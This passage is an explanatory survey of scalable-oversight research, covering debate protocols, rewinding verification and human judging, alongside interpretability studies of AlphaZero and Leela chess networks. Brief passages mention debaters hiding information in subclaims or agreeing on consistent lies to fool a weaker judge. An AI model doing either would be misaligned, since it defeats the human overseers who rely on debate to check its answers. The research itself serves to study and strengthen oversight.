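### Letting the opponent be unsure

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate* in 2024. It lets an honest debater win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any criticism a reviewer might raise.

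Their newer protocol, which first appeared in 2025, doesn't require the full argument. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to give probabilities for each subclaim and for how they go together, not say which one is wrong. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice gains points when she correctly names the direction of Bob's error, and the number of points depends on the size of the error. She can also gain points if Bob's estimates in one round don't fit his estimates in the next.

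Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being the false one. He has now rejected Alice's conclusion while calling every subclaim 90 percent likely. If Alice replies that 90 percent is too low for one of them and a person then judges it, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is

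0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice gains nothing by hiding the flaw, and Bob doesn't need to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with computation comparable to Alice's, Bob can always produce probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth.

Being cautious would also let Bob defeat some true arguments, so the protocol needs a condition under which an honest Alice wins. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. If 2 of those 8 are wrong, the majority disappears. Choosing the 2 at random gives each of the 8 studies a 25 percent chance of being wrong but overturns the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, because making one step wrong at random gives each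 step only a 10 percent chance of being wrong but always ruins the proof.

The difference matters more in longer debates, because training over *d* rounds may need on the order of ρ^*d* debates to get a useful signal. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than proofs in which every step is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use the protocol for the rest.

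The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's authors traced it to the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, and corrected it in the 2026 version. The paper acknowledges several remaining problems. Alice loses if she knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, even though both debaters know the claim is true. The guarantee concerns average rewards in training, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. Debaters might hide information in the subclaims, and people might make systematic errors when they judge the last step. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is over a billion.

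To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, the theorem assumes that she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. This assumption is especially demanding for intuitive judgments, because a network that evaluates whole positions well may not have correct answers to the subclaims.

### Checking a system that has no honest opponent

Debate gives the judge a powerful ally, because at least one debater is supposed to argue for the right answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no such ally. It relies on being able to save an AI system's state and restore it later. The system produces a complete record of a long computation, including the answers it claims a person would give wherever the computation calls for human judgment. The verifier asks about one entry, rewinds the system to the moment it finished the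 record, and asks about another. The system can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

The verifier then compares a few of the claimed human judgments with real ones. This is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judgments change. The number of judgments to check then grows roughly as 1/ε, however long the computation is. Guan and colleagues tried the method on computations that needed up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) judgments, and the verifier typically needed to check about 76. A small image classifier supplied the judgments in place of a person. The guarantee also fails if the system can store information that the rewinding doesn't erase.

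To use this method on a verdict such as "White is better", someone would first have to specify which human judgments the verdict follows from and the computation that derives it from them. Nobody has such a computation for AlphaZero's evaluations. A proof that the network had run correctly would show only that the reported number was the network's output.

Formal work on debate usually uses human judgments to define the correct answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead allow the person to make mistakes. In their model, a person tests a claim from a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots, one detail at a time. The person rejects the claim as soon as it fails a test and accepts it once it has passed enough of them.

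One example is the product of two large matrices. It is tedious to calculate, but a person can check a proposed answer with a quick random test that a wrong answer passes at most half the time. Five independent tests let a wrong answer through at most 1 time in 32. But each test also gives the person a chance to make a mistake and reject a correct answer. Someone who does each test correctly 98 percent of the time would complete all five without a mistake about 90 percent of the time, and 30 tests only about 55 percent of the time.

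Zhang and colleagues prove that if small checks are sufficiently easier to carry out than one big check, several of them can meet an accuracy target that the big check can't meet with the same total effort. Anyone applying this result still has to show how likely a false claim is to pass each check. That probability is known for a random matrix test, but not for asking an LLM why it recommends a chess move.

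### How people have done as judges

Irving and colleagues tried debate informally by having two people argue over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. Both debaters could see the photograph but the judge couldn't, and each debater could reveal a single pixel. If Alice said that a spot was the cat's green eye, Bob had to invent another green object, such as a blade of grass, and then explain why there was no more green above or below it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, but they left formal experiments for later.

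"AI safety via debate" reports accuracy only for a machine judge, which tried to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When the judge saw six random pixels, it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a wrong digit at the start. This judge lacked information, whereas a person judging AlphaZero can see the whole board but lacks the skill to evaluate it.

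Later experiments have compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise three sets of these experiments, by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), which between them used human and LLM judges. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. Michael and colleagues found that many of the human judges' errors in consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out such evidence, which helps if the judge can then understand it, but doesn't help much if the evidence is an expert's feel for a position.

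People also have trouble judging steps in isolation. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020), which Zhang and colleagues also describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is a problem for any protocol that reduces a long argument to one small claim and asks a person to judge it.

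Irving and colleagues worried about that last ruling from the start. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to an inference about "forgetful functors". Someone who knows basic mathematics could check the form of the inference without knowing what the words mean. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also expect people to judge some arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

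### When the debaters have to learn from the verdicts

The theorems about PSPACE assume that the AI system is better than a person at computation. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that its advantage more likely comes from what it has learned. They doubt that any physical computer can efficiently solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. If an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein shapes, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in practice. AlphaZero fits this description well, since it learned from its own games and has no general method for chess on boards of every size.

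In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters propose an answer to each of a series of cases and exchange arguments, and the judge rules on whether the arguments support the answer. The debaters never see the true answers and have to learn them from the rulings. Let *d* be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic strategy can make when the judge is always right and the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, if the judge makes *k* wrong rulings, every strategy must make on the order of *dk* mistakes. They also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average.

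If *d* is 10 and the judge gets 100 rulings wrong, the debaters may therefore make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction and *k* labels are wrong, the number of mistakes grows roughly as *k* plus smaller terms. A judge who is wrong 1 percent of the time could train debaters who are wrong much more often. The lower bound applies to problems that Lechner and colleagues constructed to prove it, and nobody has shown that questions about chess or physics behave the same way.

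Lechner and colleagues also question whether debaters should be opponents. They construct a problem in which opposing debaters, each using the best strategy for its own side, can be wrong in half of all rounds, however many rounds there are. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake on the same problem. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but worried that the two could agree on a set of consistent lies. In the model, cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, but a judge weaker than both has no easy way to tell whether they do.

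## How much of AlphaZero's judgment can be written in existing chess concepts?

Players often justify a move without a proof, by saying it wins a pawn or exposes the enemy king. If AlphaZero's evaluation were built from ideas like these, someone could replace the number *v* with a list of reasons. But AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so its network might have contained nothing that matches human ideas about chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network. Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author.

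### Finding human concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues define a human concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, "the player to move has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, and mobility measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took some of their concepts from the formula Stockfish 8 uses to score positions and wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or could be checkmated on the next move.

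AlphaZero's network passes each position through 20 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer. If *z* is the list of activations, the probe for a concept with a numerical score computes

*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*,

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results together and adds a constant. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best predictions on about 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful model might work out the concept for itself from the placement of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about AlphaZero.

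They scored most probes by *r*², the share of the variation in a concept that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They also tried probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. In many cases these probes did badly, which means training had made those concepts easier to read from the network.

After training, probes could predict many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. During the million training steps, the probes predicted many concepts poorly until about step 32,000, when they began to improve rapidly. Before Kramnik saw these results, he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 of its games against the version from step 32,000. That version lost 79 of 100 games to the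 one from step 64,000, which Kramnik attributed mainly to the later version's better understanding of king safety. Ordinary chess vocabulary was therefore enough to describe much of AlphaZero's early improvement.

Existing chess concepts may be less adequate for describing the finished network. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activations matched Stockfish's threat score more closely at first, then less closely. Most probes also stopped improving after about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers are either selecting a move or computing something outside their list of concepts. They also split the activations into recurring patterns without naming any concepts first, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

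### Predicting the evaluation from concepts

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts alone. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the concept scores for a position, the prediction is

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ + *b*),

where tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. They chose the weights that brought *v̂* as close as possible to the network's own *v*.

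The researchers first gave the formula only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook. They then tried six broader concepts from Stockfish. Material and space (control of territory) were the first to get weights clearly different from zero, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps and became much more important from about 32,000. The sixth, imbalance, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, ended with a weight near zero.

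Suppose the weight for material is 0.5 and the constant *b* is 0. If a player is one standard deviation ahead in material and level in everything else, the formula gives tanh(0.5), or about 0.46. If the network's own evaluation is 0.80, the concepts leave the other 0.34 unexplained. The weights show which concepts matter most to the prediction, but neither the weights nor the probes show how big this remainder usually is, so there is no single percentage of AlphaZero's judgment that existing concepts account for. The unexplained patterns in the later layers suggest that the remainder is substantial.

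Some of the remainder could still be put into familiar words. Any player can explain that an exposed king is usually more dangerous while the queens are on the board, but a formula that only adds up separate scores can't represent that interaction. Some of the remainder is also calculation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 cases where the probe was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. They suspect that AlphaZero's network already takes such captures into account, whereas Stockfish's formula doesn't need to because its search plays them out.

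Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no justification at all. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on the Ruy Lopez opening, in which many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One network gave a probability of 92.8 percent to moving the knight to f6 and 2.0 percent to moving the pawn to a6. Another gave the same moves 5.5 and 89.2 percent. If the moves are equally good, a strong preference for either is an accident of training.

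Whatever part of AlphaZero's judgment is still unexplained may be knowledge that people don't have. Schut and her colleagues search for this knowledge directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They write it as M − H, the machine's knowledge minus the human's.

### Testing whether the network uses a concept

A probe can find a concept that the network doesn't use. Imbalance seems to be an example, because a probe can read it from the early layers but not from the last one, and it contributes almost nothing to the predicted evaluation. A probe may also pick up something that tends to accompany the concept, such as missing pawns in the case of king safety. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods find correlations and don't establish causation.

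Predicting an evaluation is also not enough to justify a move. If two moves lead to positions with the same six concept scores, the formula gives both the same value and no reason to choose between them. The formula's accuracy is an average over positions from human games, but people most want an explanation when AlphaZero plays a move that the usual concepts count against. High average accuracy is weak evidence that the formula works for those moves.

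Researchers can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the move changes. They have done this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Recent Leela networks are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and have a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if the network stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of chess puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but the full network chose a different one. Of the 8,648 "forgotten puzzles" of this kind in their main set, 87.3 percent involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the full network chose a quiet move. They found that the late layers increasingly favoured safety-related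 concepts over more aggressive ones. When they pushed the activations away from safety, the network chose the winning move in 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

Changing the weight on a human concept changed the move, which is much better evidence than a probe gives. But safety was a bad reason to play those moves, so the explanation doesn't justify them.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the computation of a newer Leela network into many features, of two kinds, with only a few active at once. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature they saw responded to the same thing. The two kinds averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

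Lin and colleagues also wrote exact rules for a selection of the features. One feature marks squares that a player's own bishop can reach. When this feature was active, its rule held 98.7 percent of the time, and the feature was active in 85.8 percent of the cases the rule covered. For a feature that marks threats of checkmate by the opponent's queen, the figures were only 67.0 and 10.0 percent. Where features were active in few of the cases their rules covered, Lin and colleagues attribute some of the gap to features that are more specific than the rules, which would mean that the network draws distinctions that the ordinary chess terms in the rules leave out.

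In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. The researchers switched features off and measured the effects to trace how information about a supporting bishop on d3 contributed to the queen move. They attribute the checkmate's lower probability to too much weight on defensive considerations involving White's pawn on g2. Their explanation requires a diagram of many features, but a beginner can confirm the checkmate by looking at the board.

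### How well networks play without search

The concept studies examine the network alone, while AlphaZero in a match also searches. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play without search. They trained one with 270 million parameters to predict the score Stockfish 16 would give each legal move. The training data contained about 15 billion scores, each of which took Stockfish about a twentieth of a second, for a total of 8,864 days of computing. Without searching during play, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (very fast chess) on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

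*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search, as of April 2026. These ratings come from a list for computer programs, so subtracting 2895 from them wouldn't measure what search adds. Ratings can differ a lot even on the same site. One Leela network without search was rated above 2600 on Lichess in one study, but between 2099 and 2306 in tests by Sandmann and colleagues, who made it vary its opening moves. The ratings support the claim that a network can play like a grandmaster by intuition alone, but they are much weaker evidence that it can play better than any human that way.

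Much of this intuition also comes from search. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, and AlphaZero's learned from its own. A person who doubts the network's preference can therefore run a search again, but most lines will still end in an evaluation rather than a finished game.

Sometimes an existing chess concept can justify a judgment that a limited search can't confirm. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position where a network without search found the only move that draws, a king move to g7, and evaluated the position as a draw. The position was a *fortress*, an arrangement that the weaker side can hold however long the opponent tries to break in. A search 30 moves deep might show only that the opponent makes no progress in those 30 moves. But a person may be able to verify a fortress by listing the possible ways in and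 checking that each is guarded, so this kind of intuitive judgment can have a short justification.

### Calculation inside the network

A network that plays without a separate search program might still do some calculation internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this with Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, because these seemed most likely to require looking ahead.

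In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela has to choose the knight move from the starting position alone. If its network looks ahead, information about the later rook move should affect that choice, and Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store this information in the activations for the h4 square.

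To test this, they made a small change to the starting position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the original run. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the player's next move would land had a large effect, equivalent on average to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Other squares usually had a much smaller effect, except those directly involved in the first move or the change.

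They then found a part of the network that often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent. A probe could predict where the player's next move would land 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. The probe shows only that the information is present, but the other two experiments show that the network uses it.

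Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the exact procedure the network follows, and they tested only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Counting each player's turn as one move, he found signs of the fifth move in the network and weaker signs of the seventh, which seems to be near its limit. In 609 puzzles with alternative winning lines, disrupting the squares needed for one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one possibility. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and some puzzles showed hardly any effect from the fifth move.

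The forgotten puzzles show that this calculation doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them and found that look-ahead still occurred, with somewhat smaller effects, but the late layers overrode its result. In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so comparing the two positions with a one-move search would usually have exposed the mistake.

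When a judgment depends on hidden calculation, someone may be able to recover the line and write it out. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the line is a complete proof because Black has only one reply. Readers can check it without trusting the probe that recovered it or knowing whether the network used it. An ordinary search could find the same line, so the discovery of look-ahead does little to expand what people can check. The discovery does suggest that some of what people call intuition is calculation that the network doesn't show.

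These experiments used puzzles with one clearly best line, which are the positions most likely to have short proofs, so they don't show how much look-ahead contributes to a judgment about a quiet position. The printed calculation for AlphaZero's queen retreat ended in an evaluation after eight moves. If that evaluation contained another seven turns of look-ahead, writing them out would add about four moves, and the calculation would probably still end in an evaluation.

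## Did grandmasters learn concepts that AlphaZero had found by itself?

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted directions from its network without knowing what the directions meant, discarded almost all of them, and used some of the rest to teach four of the world's best chess players. Their 2023 preprint gives the players' results as percentages, and the 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, adds the number of puzzles each player solved. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson than before, but nobody had told them what the concepts were, so it is hard to know what they learned.

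### Finding a concept without a label

Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61 percent against the weaker one. Both were already better than any human, so their disagreements pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many others that it rates lower. The researchers recorded the network's activations at every step of these lines. As in a probe, they looked for a list of weights *w* that turns the activations *z* into a score. These weights didn't have to match a human label. They only had to give AlphaZero's preferred line a higher score than the inferior ones:

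minimise ‖*w*‖₁ such that *w* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *w* · *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) for every *t* and *j*.

Here *z*⁺(*t*) is the list of activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻(*t*, *j*) is the list after *t* moves of an inferior line that branches off at move *j*. ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the conditions as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.

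Suppose the network had only two activations and the margin was 1. In one comparison, the preferred line has activations of 0.8 and 0.3, and the inferior line has 0.3 and 0.4. In another, the preferred line has 0.9 and 0.6, and the inferior line has 0.4 and 0.3. A weight of 2 on the first activation and 0 on the second puts the preferred line ahead by exactly 1 both times, and no smaller weights achieve that margin in both. The "concept" is then a high value of the first activation. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

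One of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations. With their settings, a line ten moves deep gives at most 50 inequalities, so many different vectors could satisfy them, and a vector found this way might describe only the position it came from. They therefore looked for other positions, called the concept's *prototypes*, where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from an inferior one at every step.

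### Which concepts were worth teaching

Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could help another network. They randomly split the concept's prototype positions into a training set and a test set. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of the test positions. They trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on the training positions, then counted how often the two agreed on the test positions. For comparison, they separately trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

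In the plotted examples, student networks learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as a version of AlphaZero with another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

A concept that passes this test is useful in more than one position, but the student network was a weak player. In the plotted examples it came from training step 16,000, when Kramnik thought AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of material. A grandmaster may already know what helps such a network. Students that learned from prototypes also improved more on random positions than students that had trained on random positions, so some of what they learned from the prototypes was probably general chess skill.

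The researchers then tested whether a concept was new to people. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and found a set of basic directions for each group. They tried to rebuild the concept *w* from *k* of the human directions, *h*₁ to *h*ₖ, and from *k* of AlphaZero's, *a*₁ to *a*ₖ. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

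min ‖*w* − (*β*₁*h*₁ + … + *β*ₖ*h*ₖ)‖² − min ‖*w* − (*γ*₁*a*₁ + … + *γ*ₖ*a*ₖ)‖²,

where the researchers choose the *β*s and *γ*s that make each error as small as possible. If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the score is 0.08. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts still left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both. According to Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Schut then went through the survivors herself to make sure they weren't silly.

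Evidence that AlphaZero has learned things people haven't also comes from comparing its games with human games. In one late layer of its network, the representations of positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, about 5 percent more than the 7,857 for positions from human games. In the other layer, the difference was about 3.5 percent. The raw positions spanned nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people, so the extra directions in the network don't simply come from greater variety on the board.

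But games are a poor record of what a player knows. A grandmaster may understand an idea that is rarely played because opponents avoid it or it takes too long to calculate during a game. A high novelty score therefore shows only that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Schut and colleagues also point out that a new concept can be closely related to old ones and differ only in the kind of position where it applies.

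### A move that provokes a weakness

One of the concepts includes a position from the opening in which a grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3. This natural move brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

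The pawn matters a few moves later. After Black castles and the players exchange knights, White's queen captures a pawn on d4 and Black moves a knight to g4. White takes the knight, lets Black's bishop capture the queen, and then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, with no immediate checkmate or other quick gain. White is still better, because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

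This comparison comes closest to a short justification in the study. Anyone who can follow chess notation can play through both lines and confirm that they differ by only one pawn. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, sets the two lines side by side and adds another reason for the move. If White plays the bishop to e3 at once, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and push the f-pawn, with a good position. That plan is weaker when the h-pawn is on h6. A strong player can test this argument too, but still has to judge the final positions by intuition or use a chess program.

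Kim says a grandmaster who saw AlphaZero's line called the move "clever" because of the weakness it provokes. Kim says she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand this one example. The grandmaster's remark is short because grandmasters already know why a pawn on h6 can be a problem.

Another prototype of the same concept looks very different. AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 on move 21, and its line runs for twelve moves. In that line, White pushes the b-pawn from in front of its own king, gives up a knight, and ends up "better". The grandmaster saw several uses for the queen move, such as stopping a black knight from reaching e4 and protecting the pawn on f4, but described the plan of pushing the b-pawn as "not natural".

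Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these two positions have in common. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description fits the examples, but it also fits many other good moves, and a player couldn't use it to decide when to put the bishop on g5 instead of e3. Still, the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

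Grandmasters failed to learn some of the other concepts. The preprint includes an example that is missing from the main text of the journal version. Of the 13 concepts in the experiment, players did better on 8 after the lesson, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Kim says there were some concepts that none of the experts learned. But each player studied a different set, so a failure means only that one person didn't learn the concept from a handful of examples, and another grandmaster might have learned it.

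### What the scores show

The four participants were all current or former holders of world championship titles. Schut and colleagues chose players at this level because they thought such players might just be able to learn concepts beyond current human knowledge. According to the Lichess post, they were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's play as a co-author of the earlier work on human concepts. The published scores are anonymous, so nobody outside the study can tell whether that experience helped.

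The players worked at home. They had two hours to solve the first set of puzzles, one hour to study AlphaZero's answers, and two hours to solve a new set on the same concepts. Each set had 12 puzzles, so they had about ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each answer. A move counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and according to the preprint, the right move for the wrong reason counted as wrong.

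| Player | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four (added up here) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The journal version prints player 4's score after the lesson as 7 of 15 puzzles, but the preprint's score of 44 percent and the journal version's reported gain of 6 percentage points both fit 7 of 16. Either way, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

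Player 1 accounts for 5 of the 11 extra puzzles solved. The other three players went from solving 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the lesson had no effect. The result for all four players is harder to attribute to chance, but the journal version probably overstates its certainty. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But it also reports that scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32 and puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

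Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts from the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two sets at random, so nobody deliberately made the later ones easier. But the experiment had no control group, which could have solved both sets without a lesson or studied AlphaZero's answers to unrelated positions in between. The experiment with network students included a comparison of this kind. It was more necessary for the grandmasters, because people can guess what an experiment is about.

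The puzzles came from positions where even an older, superhuman version of AlphaZero had chosen a move other than the solution, and they included no ordinary positions where the obvious move was best. A player could have noticed that the natural move was often wrong, and might have scored higher just by considering strange moves more often, without learning any concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for unusual ideas routinely, which makes the effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. Including ordinary positions would have been a better safeguard, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would have started getting those positions wrong.

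The scoring also counts AlphaZero's move as the right one. But McGrath and colleagues' comparison of training runs on the Ruy Lopez suggests that some of AlphaZero's preferences are accidents. A student who learned such a preference would play more like AlphaZero but no better. Schut and colleagues' method is meant to ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, which reduces this problem. A more independent test would have another strong program play out both AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's many times.

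The Lichess writer doubts that the players lacked the concepts in the first place, and thinks people often see an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move later in the line. In the bishop example, a grandmaster surely knows that a pawn on h6 can weaken a king, but may not see that the weakness makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. If so, AlphaZero's advantage in that position is mostly calculation, and the lesson could have helped by showing players which unlikely moves deserve a closer look. That would still be worth learning, and AlphaZero's own network guides its search in much the same way.

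### What the players took away

The researchers never named a concept or stated a rule. They showed AlphaZero's lines and relied on the grandmasters' ability to "connect the dots", as Kim puts it. Her results with scrambled networks had given her a good reason to leave out explanations. But this means that, to the extent the teaching worked, it worked without an argument anyone could check.

The players may have learned something broader than the concepts the researchers meant to teach. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. A grandmaster could notice these habits after an hour with AlphaZero's lines and use them in many of the new puzzles. A short rule such as "don't reject a move just because it gives up material" reminds a player to keep looking but doesn't identify which sacrifices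 work.

If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them much as the network student did, by seeing examples and applying what they had picked up to new positions. A grandmaster who then finds AlphaZero's move may be able to give reasons for it that other players can test on the board. But the grandmaster's feeling that the position resembles those in the lesson is another intuitive judgment. The grandmaster's agreement also wouldn't independently support AlphaZero's verdict, because the grandmaster learned the idea from AlphaZero.

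Kim finds it remarkable that the players changed as much as they did, since coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching a player this good one new thing. That is also a reason to be cautious about concluding that the players learned three or four unnamed concepts in an hour. They may instead have changed what they were looking for, which could happen much faster.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

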